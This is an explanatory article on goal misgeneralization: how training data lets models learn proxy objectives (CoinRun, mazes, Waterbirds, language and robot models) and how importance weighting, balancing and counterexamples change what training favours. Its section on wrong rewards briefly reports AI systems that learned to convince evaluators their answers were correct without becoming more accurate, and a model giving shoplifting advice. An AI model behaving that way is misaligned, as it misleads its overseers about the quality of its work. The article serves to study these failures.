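# Reweighting training data to separate intended objectives from proxy objectives

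## What are intended and proxy objectives, and why does training confuse them?

Machine-learning models learn their objectives from examples, and more than one objective can fit the same examples. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting the way Alice prefers" produced the same bookings, and the training data didn't distinguish between them. When the pandemic starts, Alice prefers video calls, but an assistant that learned the restaurant objective keeps reserving tables as competently as before.

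The *intended objective* is what the designers want the model to pursue or predict, in this case Alice's preference. A *proxy objective* is a different objective, or a feature of the input, that agrees with the intended one on most or all of the training data. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy there. A scheduler that crashed or booked tables at random would instead show a failure of capability. In one family of remedies, developers make the rare examples that separate the two objectives count for more in training, through importance weights or balancing, or add new examples of that kind. How well this works depends on what is scored during training.

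### Counterexamples and groups

A *counterexample* is a training example on which the proxy and the intended objective require different behaviour. If Alice had once asked for a phone call instead of dinner when she had flu, that request would have been a counterexample for the scheduler.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give an exact version for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their unit is the level, one particular layout of the agent's environment. Write $R$ for the true goal, $\tilde R$ for the proxy goal, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward under $R$ (with later rewards discounted) that a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, can expect in level $\theta$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is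 also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

The running example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, a mouse that heads for the corner earns full reward, so training on that level gives no signal against the proxy goal of reaching the corner, however often the mouse repeats it. A level with the cheese elsewhere is distinguishing, meaning that at least one policy that is perfect for the proxy falls short on the true goal.

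For classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, the usual term is *spurious correlation*, meaning a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds to study one. They pasted photographs of waterbirds mostly onto water backgrounds and landbirds mostly onto land backgrounds. The task is to identify the type of bird, and the background is the proxy. A *group* is all the examples that share the same correct answer and proxy value, so Waterbirds has four. Groups that follow the correlation are called majority groups, and those that break it are called minority groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

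### What plain training scores

A *loss* is a number for how bad the model's output is on one example. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; in practice developers mostly use smoother versions that also penalise misplaced confidence. *Plain training* (empirical risk minimisation, in the literature) looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, counting each example equally:

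$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

The formula doesn't measure which feature produced an answer or how the model behaves outside the data. If one model relies on the bird and another on the background, but their outputs match on all $n$ examples, they get the same score. Shah, Varma and colleagues warn that two settings of the parameters can both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which settings training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution that its design and training method favour) and on chance, such as the random starting values.

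*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a very small example of this, a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new pictures of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test cannot distinguish them. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted category. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule, though people would find it obvious. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have learned this particular shortcut,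 so the rule learned depended on the architecture as well as the data.

### A dataset of 1,000 examples

The stars and moons data had no counterexamples, but datasets often have a few. Take 1,000 training examples with two possible answers, A and B. The proxy agrees with the correct answer on 960 of them and disagrees on 40, and A and B are equally common in each set. One candidate rule follows the proxy, and the other follows the intended feature. The intended feature is harder to read because the bird may be small or half hidden behind a reed, so the second rule errs on 5% of the examples in every group.

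| Group | Examples | Errors of the proxy rule | Errors of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, proxy indicates A | 480 | 0 | 24 |
| Answer B, proxy indicates B | 480 | 0 | 24 |
| Answer A, proxy indicates B | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Answer B, proxy indicates A | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 50 (5%) |

The numbers are invented, but the proportions are close to those of common test datasets. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes several datasets, including Waterbirds, in which the proxy agrees with the answer on 95% of training images.

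Plain training, which minimizes the number of errors, picks the proxy rule because it makes 40 errors and the intended rule makes 50. In general, it picks the proxy rule whenever the share of counterexamples is smaller than the intended rule's error rate. Adding more data in the same proportions doesn't change the choice, since with 10,000 examples the proxy rule would make 400 errors and the intended rule 500. If the model detected the intended feature more accurately, so that the intended rule's error rate fell to 3%, that rule would make only 30 errors on the same data and training would pick it.

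A model could use both features, but that barely helps here. The two rules give different answers on 86 examples. The proxy is right on 48 of those and the intended rule on 38, so a model makes the fewest errors by following the proxy whenever they conflict. A loss that scores confidence would favor lower confidence on those examples, but the model's answers would stay the same. This assumes that each feature indicates only A or B. A model that could also distinguish a clear view of the bird from a poor one might follow the intended rule instead when the view is clear, and real networks often learn something between the two rules.

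### Why a proxy can win a tie

If the intended rule also erred on exactly 4% of examples, the average loss would not favor either rule. Experiments suggest that training would still tend to favor whichever feature is simpler or easier to extract.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect. On synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the answer less well than the complex ones.

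Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this preference into a calculation. They treat a trained network as if it were the shortest possible description of its data. A rule then has a fixed cost $L$, the bits needed to write the rule down, and a running cost $D$, the extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. With $N$ examples the total is $L + N D$. If the intended rule is more complex but more accurate, the two totals are equal at

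$$N^{*}=\frac{L_{\text{intended}}-L_{\text{proxy}}}{D_{\text{proxy}}-D_{\text{intended}}}$$

The proxy is the shorter description of the data until the amount of data exceeds $N^{*}$, when the intended rule becomes shorter. When networks were trained on coloured digits with varying amounts of data, the predicted and measured points at which they switched from relying on one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976. This is strong support, though from only one semi-synthetic task.

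By the same formula, more data will not help when the proxy is both simpler and more accurate, as in the 1,000-example dataset, because no positive $N^{*}$ exists. Marty and colleagues observed a related effect when they added watermarks that were harder to learn than digit shape but predicted the answer better. With enough data, the networks relied less on shape and more on the watermarks.

A related cause is that proxies can be easier to perceive than the intended features. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They drew a circle and a square in each image and made the colour of each shape predict the class with 90% reliability. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape, and when the size difference was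 big enough, it did so even if the larger shape was less reliable. This may partly explain why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, are such effective proxies. In other experiments, linear models showed little of this bias and deeper networks showed more.

How often a feature appears in the training data also affects how it is learnt. Lim and colleagues show that in linear networks, a feature shared by most of the examples has a larger eigenvalue $\lambda$. The remaining error along that feature shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the training time, so the network learns the common feature first. That feature also keeps a larger influence on the output after training has converged, provided that examples of the same kind vary among themselves, as real ones do. The proof covers only linear networks, but experiments with larger networks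 gave consistent results.

Agents may also learn a proxy because they meet it more often than the intended goal and so get more frequent feedback. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call such proxies "denser" and expect them to be easier to learn. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love. The analogy is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments on images.

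### Worst-group error

An average error of 4% looks fine, and it conceals a rule that fails on every single counterexample. *Worst-group error* is the error rate on the group where the model does worst:

$$\max_{g}\;\Pr(\text{the model errs}\mid\text{the example belongs to group } g)$$

For the proxy rule this is 100%, and for the intended rule it is 5%. The ranking by average error has turned round.

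Real networks show the same gap. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image network on Waterbirds with standard training and got 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% in the worst group. When they stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the result of using the proxy alone. The gap persists in newer work. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) reports 95.3% average accuracy and 40.5% in the worst group after training on a random 5% of Waterbirds.

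To use this measure, someone has to know what the proxy is and sort the test examples by it, so it won't detect a proxy that nobody suspects. The measure is also imprecise when groups are small. With 20 examples in a group, one mistake changes the group's error rate by five percentage points.

### A wrong reward and an ambiguous dataset

A model can also pursue the wrong objective because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that learned from human feedback on their answers. They became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers did not become more accurate. The training signal itself favoured the unwanted behaviour. Researchers call this problem goal misspecification or, when a system exploits the flaw, specification gaming.

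Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the training signal is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites CoinRun, a video game in which the agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, but learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had been throughout training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the contrast as incorrect versus underspecified specifications. In the 1,000-example dataset, every label is correct, including those on the 40 counterexamples, but 40 are too few to outweigh the intended rule's errors.

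We can tell the two problems apart by checking which behaviour the training signal would score higher on a counterexample. If it would favour the intended behaviour, the signal is sound and more counterexamples can help, but if it would favour the proxy behaviour, more counterexamples make the problem worse. For example, if careless annotators had labelled those 40 birds by their backgrounds, the proxy rule would have made no errors, and giving the 40 extra weight would only have penalised the intended rule more.

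It is sometimes unclear whether a model misbehaves because its training data didn't separate the intended objective from a proxy or because its reward was wrong. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Perhaps its training data contained too few harmful questions to separate "give an informative answer" from "give an informative answer if the question is harmless". But OpenAI had also told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice had they seen it. Shah, Varma and colleagues leave the question open. Work on reweighting generally assumes that the reward is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that it is reliable on distinguishing levels, where the two objectives call for different behaviour, but they grant that real reward functions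 may be wrong in exactly these rare situations.

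## In which known cases did a trained model pursue the proxy?

Game-playing agents provide the clearest cases, because researchers can move the goal and see where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues published the first such experiments with deep reinforcement learning. They also formally defined goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new setting but its behaviour there is still goal-directed.

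To make "goal-directed" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of one run. One explanation treats the policy as an agent that tries to score well on some reward function $R$. The other treats it as a device, a fixed rule $d$ that maps observations to actions without aiming at anything. Since nobody knows the goal or the rule in advance, each explanation averages over all the candidates, with a prior weight $w$ for each:

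$$P_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R),\qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}w(d)\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

The policy counts as goal-directed if $P_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>P_{\text{device}}(\tau)$ on average over its runs in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues tested this on a small grid with hand-written policies. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old location had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, so that policy had a capability failure. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the researchers had to judge the policies in the games below by their behaviour.

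Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that covers any learning system. They add the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended objective in the new setting. The model doesn't have to represent a goal internally, as long as its behaviour fits one.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for a model to pursue the proxy. First, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since an agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail in a new setting without pursuing any goal. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training and stop correlating with it later. Neither condition guarantees a failure, but both are easy to meet, because almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

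### Games and mazes

The monster game in this table comes from Shah and colleagues, and the other games come from Langosco and colleagues. The reward was correct in all of the games.

| Game | Intended objective | Proxy | Agreement in training | A counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Collect the coin | Run to the right-hand end | Every level | A level with the coin partway along |
| Cheese maze | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-right corner | Every level | A maze with the cheese elsewhere |
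| Line maze | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | Every level | A maze with a red line and a yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | High but imperfect; chests outnumbered keys two to one | A level with more keys than chests |
| Monster game | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect shields as well as apples, even with no monsters left | Almost every step, because monsters were nearly always present | Play after the last monster has gone |

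When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in CoinRun, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this agent to explain the term.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often it would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than the invisible one, so the real coin may have attracted the agent somewhat. The attraction can't have been strong, because when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

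In the cheese maze, the mouse likewise ignored the cheese and went to the corner. In keys and chests, by contrast, the proxy is a means to the goal. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, and the delay lowered its return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show the keys it is already carrying.

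"Collect keys" only approximately describes what that agent learned, since it sometimes visited chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reused the game but found it hard to define a proxy goal for it, so they counted the keys the mouse carried. Their test levels have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has collected too many. Agents with lower returns carried more keys, which suggests that they were still competent but had the wrong priority.

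The monster game shows that an agent can pursue a proxy even when its training data contain some evidence against it. Apples earn a point, colliding with a monster loses one, and a shield earns nothing but destroys the next monster that hits the agent. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes and another on 200-step episodes, then tested both for 200 steps. Although the first agent had earned points for apples in training, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples than the second agent. The failure was partial, somewhere between the intended behaviour and always putting shields first. Training on 100-step episodes, which include some time without monsters, removed the failure.

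In another of their games, the agent creates the new setting itself. It earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping better always earned it more points, so it improved in the same way under "chop as fast as possible" as it would have under "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. An almost bare field is the counterexample that separates the two objectives, and the agent rarely saw one early on because it couldn't yet chop well enough to produce it.

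### Telling one proxy from another

After a single altered test, several proxies can usually still explain an agent's behavior. In CoinRun, the coin sat beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that runs past a moved coin could be following "move right" or "move to the wall". Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by using an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent following "move to the wall" should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

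The same training run also produced a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same levels, so someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

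The line maze is harder to interpret. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way). This suggests that the agent had learned colour rather than shape. Nothing in training indicated that shape mattered more than colour, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

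Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the result with more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that shrinking the original game's images for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time, so they built a simpler maze where both were always visible. Their first agent still preferred the gem, as did most of the next 100, which differed only in their random seed. But when they swapped the red line for a green one, many agents chose the line.

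They attribute this to the network receiving each image as three separate channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using just one of those channels. On a black background, an agent that uses the green channel can see a yellow gem but not a red line, so it will appear to prefer yellow. The channel an agent comes to rely on varies arbitrarily with the seed. This explanation fits the results fairly well. In a regression across 100 agents, the choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variance in the choice between the gem and the red line.

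"Yellow" is a human description of the proxy, so a counterexample that breaks this description may leave intact the proxy the agent actually learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to find objects such as a red cross and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, so the gem result does not show that agents generally favour colour over shape.

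Brown and Young also checked whether choices between unfamiliar objects were coherent enough to count as goals. For each agent, they fitted one score per object to some of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 90% of the time. They also found that goals from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so the current training data may not explain everything an agent pursues.

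Sometimes no single proxy explains a network's behavior. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network from Langosco and colleagues that was trained to find cheese placed anywhere in the top-right five-by-five region of a maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a fork, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and it was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

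Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that track the position of the cheese. When they edited just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer, the mouse often headed for the place they had marked. The network had evidently learned something close to both objectives, and which one the mouse pursued depended on its surroundings.

### Language models

The smallest language-model case involves no weight updates. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, with ten example dialogues. In each, the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables in an expression and then evaluates it. The intended objective was to ask only for missing values, and the proxy was to ask at least one question before answering. Both objectives fit all ten dialogues. Gopher could handle expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2,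 it replied "What's 6?" A dialogue with no unknowns and an immediate answer would have been a counterexample to the proxy.

In larger training sets, the form of a sentence can become a proxy for its subject. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 facts. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had its own grammatical pattern. The intended objective was to complete the fact from its meaning, but the pattern alone was always enough to identify the kind of answer. On counterexamples, such as a fact about a country stated in the pattern used for genres, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94% to 40%, and the smaller models' accuracy also dropped sharply.

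Memorisation could also produce high scores, so Shaib and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts. A model that had memorised which names go together would answer correctly in any pattern, and one that had memorised whole prompts would fail when synonyms replaced some of the words. The OLMo-2 models did neither, and within the familiar pattern they scored at least 90% even when antonyms reversed the meaning of the prompt. When random words filled the same grammatical slots, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%, so the pattern alone wasn't enough to produce high scores.

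The evidence about models that Shaib and colleagues did not train is weaker. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short texts, its accuracy dropped from 69% on "in-domain" templates to 36% on "cross-domain" ones. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o was trained on those templates. They also had to count a template as in-domain whenever the model had already answered correctly with it. This sorting puts the easier prompts in the in-domain group, so it would produce some gap even in a model that did not rely on the proxy.

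More recent work has studied language models that use tools. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which call for a Python interpreter. They put a label resembling a web-index tag before every factual question but no maths problem. The intended objective was to search when the question requires it, and the proxy was to search when the label appears. Training contained no counterexamples, such as a maths problem with the label. On school-level maths problems, adding the label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%.

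Accuracy on those problems was 84.4% without the label and 83.0% with it, so a test of final answers would hardly have revealed the searches. The reward also depended only on the final answer, so a correct answer earned full marks even after a needless search. The failure was therefore partly due to a flawed reward, and more labelled maths problems would not have penalised the searches directly. Yang and colleagues instead had another language model judge each tool call and subtracted half a point for each unnecessary one, which reduced the searches to almost zero.

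The labels didn't always affect which tool the model used. When the maths problems carried code-themed labels, the model made few extra Python calls on factual questions. It had barely improved at maths during training, and Yang and colleagues suspect that a model learns to associate a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. That would fit the first precondition, that training must teach robust skills. The label's meaning also mattered, since code-themed labels on the factual questions raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 percentage points. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

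### Cases that nobody set out to produce

Researchers deliberately introduced the proxy in nearly all of these cases, so the cases show that the failure can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues admit this about many of their own examples.

Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose unplanned, in an agent from an earlier project on learning by imitation. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following an expert partner. The partner was always right in training, so "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow the partner" led to the same behaviour whenever the partner was present. An example with a partner that made mistakes would have distinguished the two objectives. When Shah and colleagues supplied such a partner, the agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next and did far worse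 than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

Medical image classifiers have produced unplanned cases too. Shah and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and a pneumonia classifier that partly relied on which hospital had taken the X-ray. The counterexamples are a harmless lesion next to a ruler and a healthy patient at a hospital with many severe cases. The well-known classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow is not an unplanned case, because its makers deliberately chose only snowy pictures of wolves.

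The best recent evidence comes from robotics. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Developers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with tiny shifts in the starting positions. The intended objective is to find and move the object that the instruction names. The proxy objective, repeating the usual movement for the scene, gives almost the same result in nearly every demonstration, but a different result when the object is moved.

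Models that scored above 90% on LIBERO nearly collapsed when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. When asked to pick up the salad dressing, one model grasped a can of soup that stood in its place. When the bottle was removed, the model closed its gripper on empty air, and it made almost the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". The instruction can matter little when training and test scenes are alike. In *LangForce* (2026), which used a different set of 24 tasks, a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that had them.

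These results suggest that the models follow the scene and ignore the words, but other models seem to do the reverse. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" alone could trigger a downward movement that had accompanied it in training, wherever the red object now was.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these two proxies in six models, much as the passable wall did in CoinRun. When they moved the requested object, five models almost always went to its place in training, and the sixth usually did. Either "do what this scene usually calls for" or "go where the named object usually is" could explain this, so they also left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the place the original task called for. The other three mostly went to the newly requested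 object's usual place in training, even though it wasn't there.

In one model in the second group, π0.5, attention to the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. Zhang and colleagues blocked each of the two routes by which the instruction can influence the arm. The model normally reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. It did so in none with the route through the image blocked, and in 64 with the direct route from words to movement blocked. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, so the proxy was barely needed there. But because the proxy and the image pointed to the same place, training on the demonstrations did little to discourage the proxy.

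## How do weights, balancing and counterexamples change what training favours?

Plain training favours the proxy rule in the 1,000-example dataset because counterexamples are rare. A developer who wants the model to do equally well in all four groups can score it as though the groups were equally common, and the intended rule then scores much better than the proxy. The developer can do this with importance weights, which change the loss, or by repeating, discarding or adding examples, which changes the dataset.

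### Where the weights come from

Let $p$ be the distribution that produced the training examples, and $q$ the *target distribution*, the mix of cases on which the developer wants a low loss. The developer only has examples from $p$, but can rewrite the expected loss under $q$ by multiplying and dividing by $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell]=\sum_{x,y}q(x,y)\,\ell(\theta;x,y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(\theta;x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q}{p}\,\ell\right]$$

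The ratio $w=q/p$ is the importance weight. A case that is three times as common in the target distribution as in the training data gets a weight of 3. Statisticians use the same identity to estimate averages under distributions that are hard to sample from, as Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Training minimises the weighted average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$, which approaches the expected loss under $q$ as the dataset grows.

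The derivation divides by $p$, so every case that can occur under $q$ must also be able to occur under $p$. If the training data had no waterbirds on land, the weight for that group would be a quarter divided by zero, which is undefined.

The ratio also has to be known, and for raw images nobody knows it. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. Estimates of the ratio get much worse when the two distributions are far apart.

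Weights are easier to calculate when the data is divided into groups. If only the proportions of the groups differ between training and target, every example in group $g$ has the weight $q(g)/p(g)$, and $p(g)$ can be found by counting the training examples in each group. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, explicitly assume that examples within a group have the same distribution in training and under the target. If all the training photographs of waterbirds on land came from one car park, a large weight would teach the model more about that car park without teaching it about fields.

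### The 1,000 examples with equal groups

Suppose the target share for each of the four groups is 25%. Each majority group has 480 examples and should count as 250, so its weight is 250/480, or 0.52. Each minority group has 20 examples and should count as 250, so its weight is 250/20, or 12.5.

| Group | Examples | Weight | Weighted errors of the proxy rule | Weighted errors of the intended rule |
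|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, proxy indicates A | 480 | 0.52 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Answer B, proxy indicates B | 480 | 0.52 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Answer A, proxy indicates B | 20 | 12.5 | 250 | 12.5 |
| Answer B, proxy indicates A | 20 | 12.5 | 250 | 12.5 |
| All | 1,000 | | 500 (50%) | 50 (5%) |

The proxy rule's error rises from 4% to 50%, because under this target an example with answer A is as likely to carry the proxy for B as the proxy for A. The intended rule's error stays at 5% because it errs equally often in every group. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) weight each example by one over its group's share of the data. This gives weights of 2.08 and 50, four times those in the table, so they favour the same model.

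The groups have to be defined by both the answer and the proxy. Answers A and B are already equally common here, so balancing only the answers would give every example a weight of 1 and change nothing.

### Repeating, discarding and collecting examples

*Oversampling* repeats the minority examples. If each of the 40 counterexamples appears 24 times, every group has 480 entries. In practice, developers usually draw each training example by picking a group at random and then a random example from that group. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that this is equivalent on average to weighting the loss.

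*Subsampling* keeps all 20 examples in each minority group and a random 20 from each majority group. The proxy rule makes 40 errors on the resulting 80 examples, and the intended rule makes about four. Developers could instead keep the original data and collect 460 new counterexamples for each minority group.

All these methods have the same target, but they differ in how much the measured error varies by chance. The intended rule's true error is 5%, and the last column of this table gives the typical chance variation in its measured error.

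| Method | Training examples | New examples to label | Typical variation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,000 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Oversampling | 1,920, of which 1,000 are distinct | 0 | 1.8 |
| Subsampling | 80 | 0 | 2.4 |
| New counterexamples | 1,920 | 920 | 0.5 |

Without weights, the variation would be 0.7 points. Weighting increases it because half of the score depends on 40 examples, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about 154 equally weighted examples. A mistake on a counterexample adds 1.25 points to the weighted error, while a mistake in a majority group adds 0.05 points. Oversampling has the same weakness, since 24 copies of a photograph contain no more information than one.

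Only new counterexamples reduce the variation, but finding them can take a lot of work. If they turn up at the original rate of 4%, developers will have to look through about 23,000 examples to find 920. The other methods require no new answers, but someone must know the proxy's value in each existing example to assign that example to a group.

Subsampling does well in experiments even though it discards data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on two image and two text datasets. Accuracy in the worst group averaged 73.5% with plain training, 78.4% with group-balanced sampling and 78.8% with subsampling. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves only 224 training images, less than 5% of the total. Subsampling took a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 33 for balanced sampling.

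This might mean that the test tasks are too easy, or that balanced sampling makes poor use of the extra data. Idrissi and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They also tested balancing by answer alone. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, this made almost no difference (68.0%, against 67.6% for plain training), as expected, because the three possible answers are already equally common.

In theory, weighting can outperform subsampling when the model is small relative to its data. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analysed linear classifiers with too few parameters to fit every example. With unlimited data, the two methods gave the same result. With limited data, weighting had clearly lower error, because subsampling leaves fewer examples for the same number of parameters. Idrissi and colleagues trained networks large enough to memorise minority examples,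 which may be why they saw no advantage from weighting.

There is also some direct evidence that group balance itself improves worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues trained networks normally and then retrained only the last layer on held-out examples, a method that takes little compute and often improves worst-group accuracy. They suspected that it helps because networks compress the internal representations of training examples but not of held-out ones. Their experiments didn't support this. Retraining gave no improvement over plain training when the held-out examples had the same group proportions as the training set, but it gave a large improvement when the groups were better balanced.

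### How much weight is enough

In the 1,000-example dataset, the intended rule wins long before the groups are equal. Give each majority example a weight of 1 and each counterexample a weight of $w$. The proxy rule then has $40w$ weighted errors, and the intended rule has $48+2w$. The intended rule wins if

$$40w>48+2w,\quad\text{that is,}\quad w>\frac{48}{38}\approx1.26$$

Full balance corresponds to $w=24$, so about a twentieth of that weight is enough. Adding eleven new counterexamples would also change which rule training favours, if the intended rule errs on 5% of them as well.

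More generally, let $m$ be the share of counterexamples and $e$ the intended rule's error rate in every group. The threshold is

$$w>\frac{e\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-e)}$$

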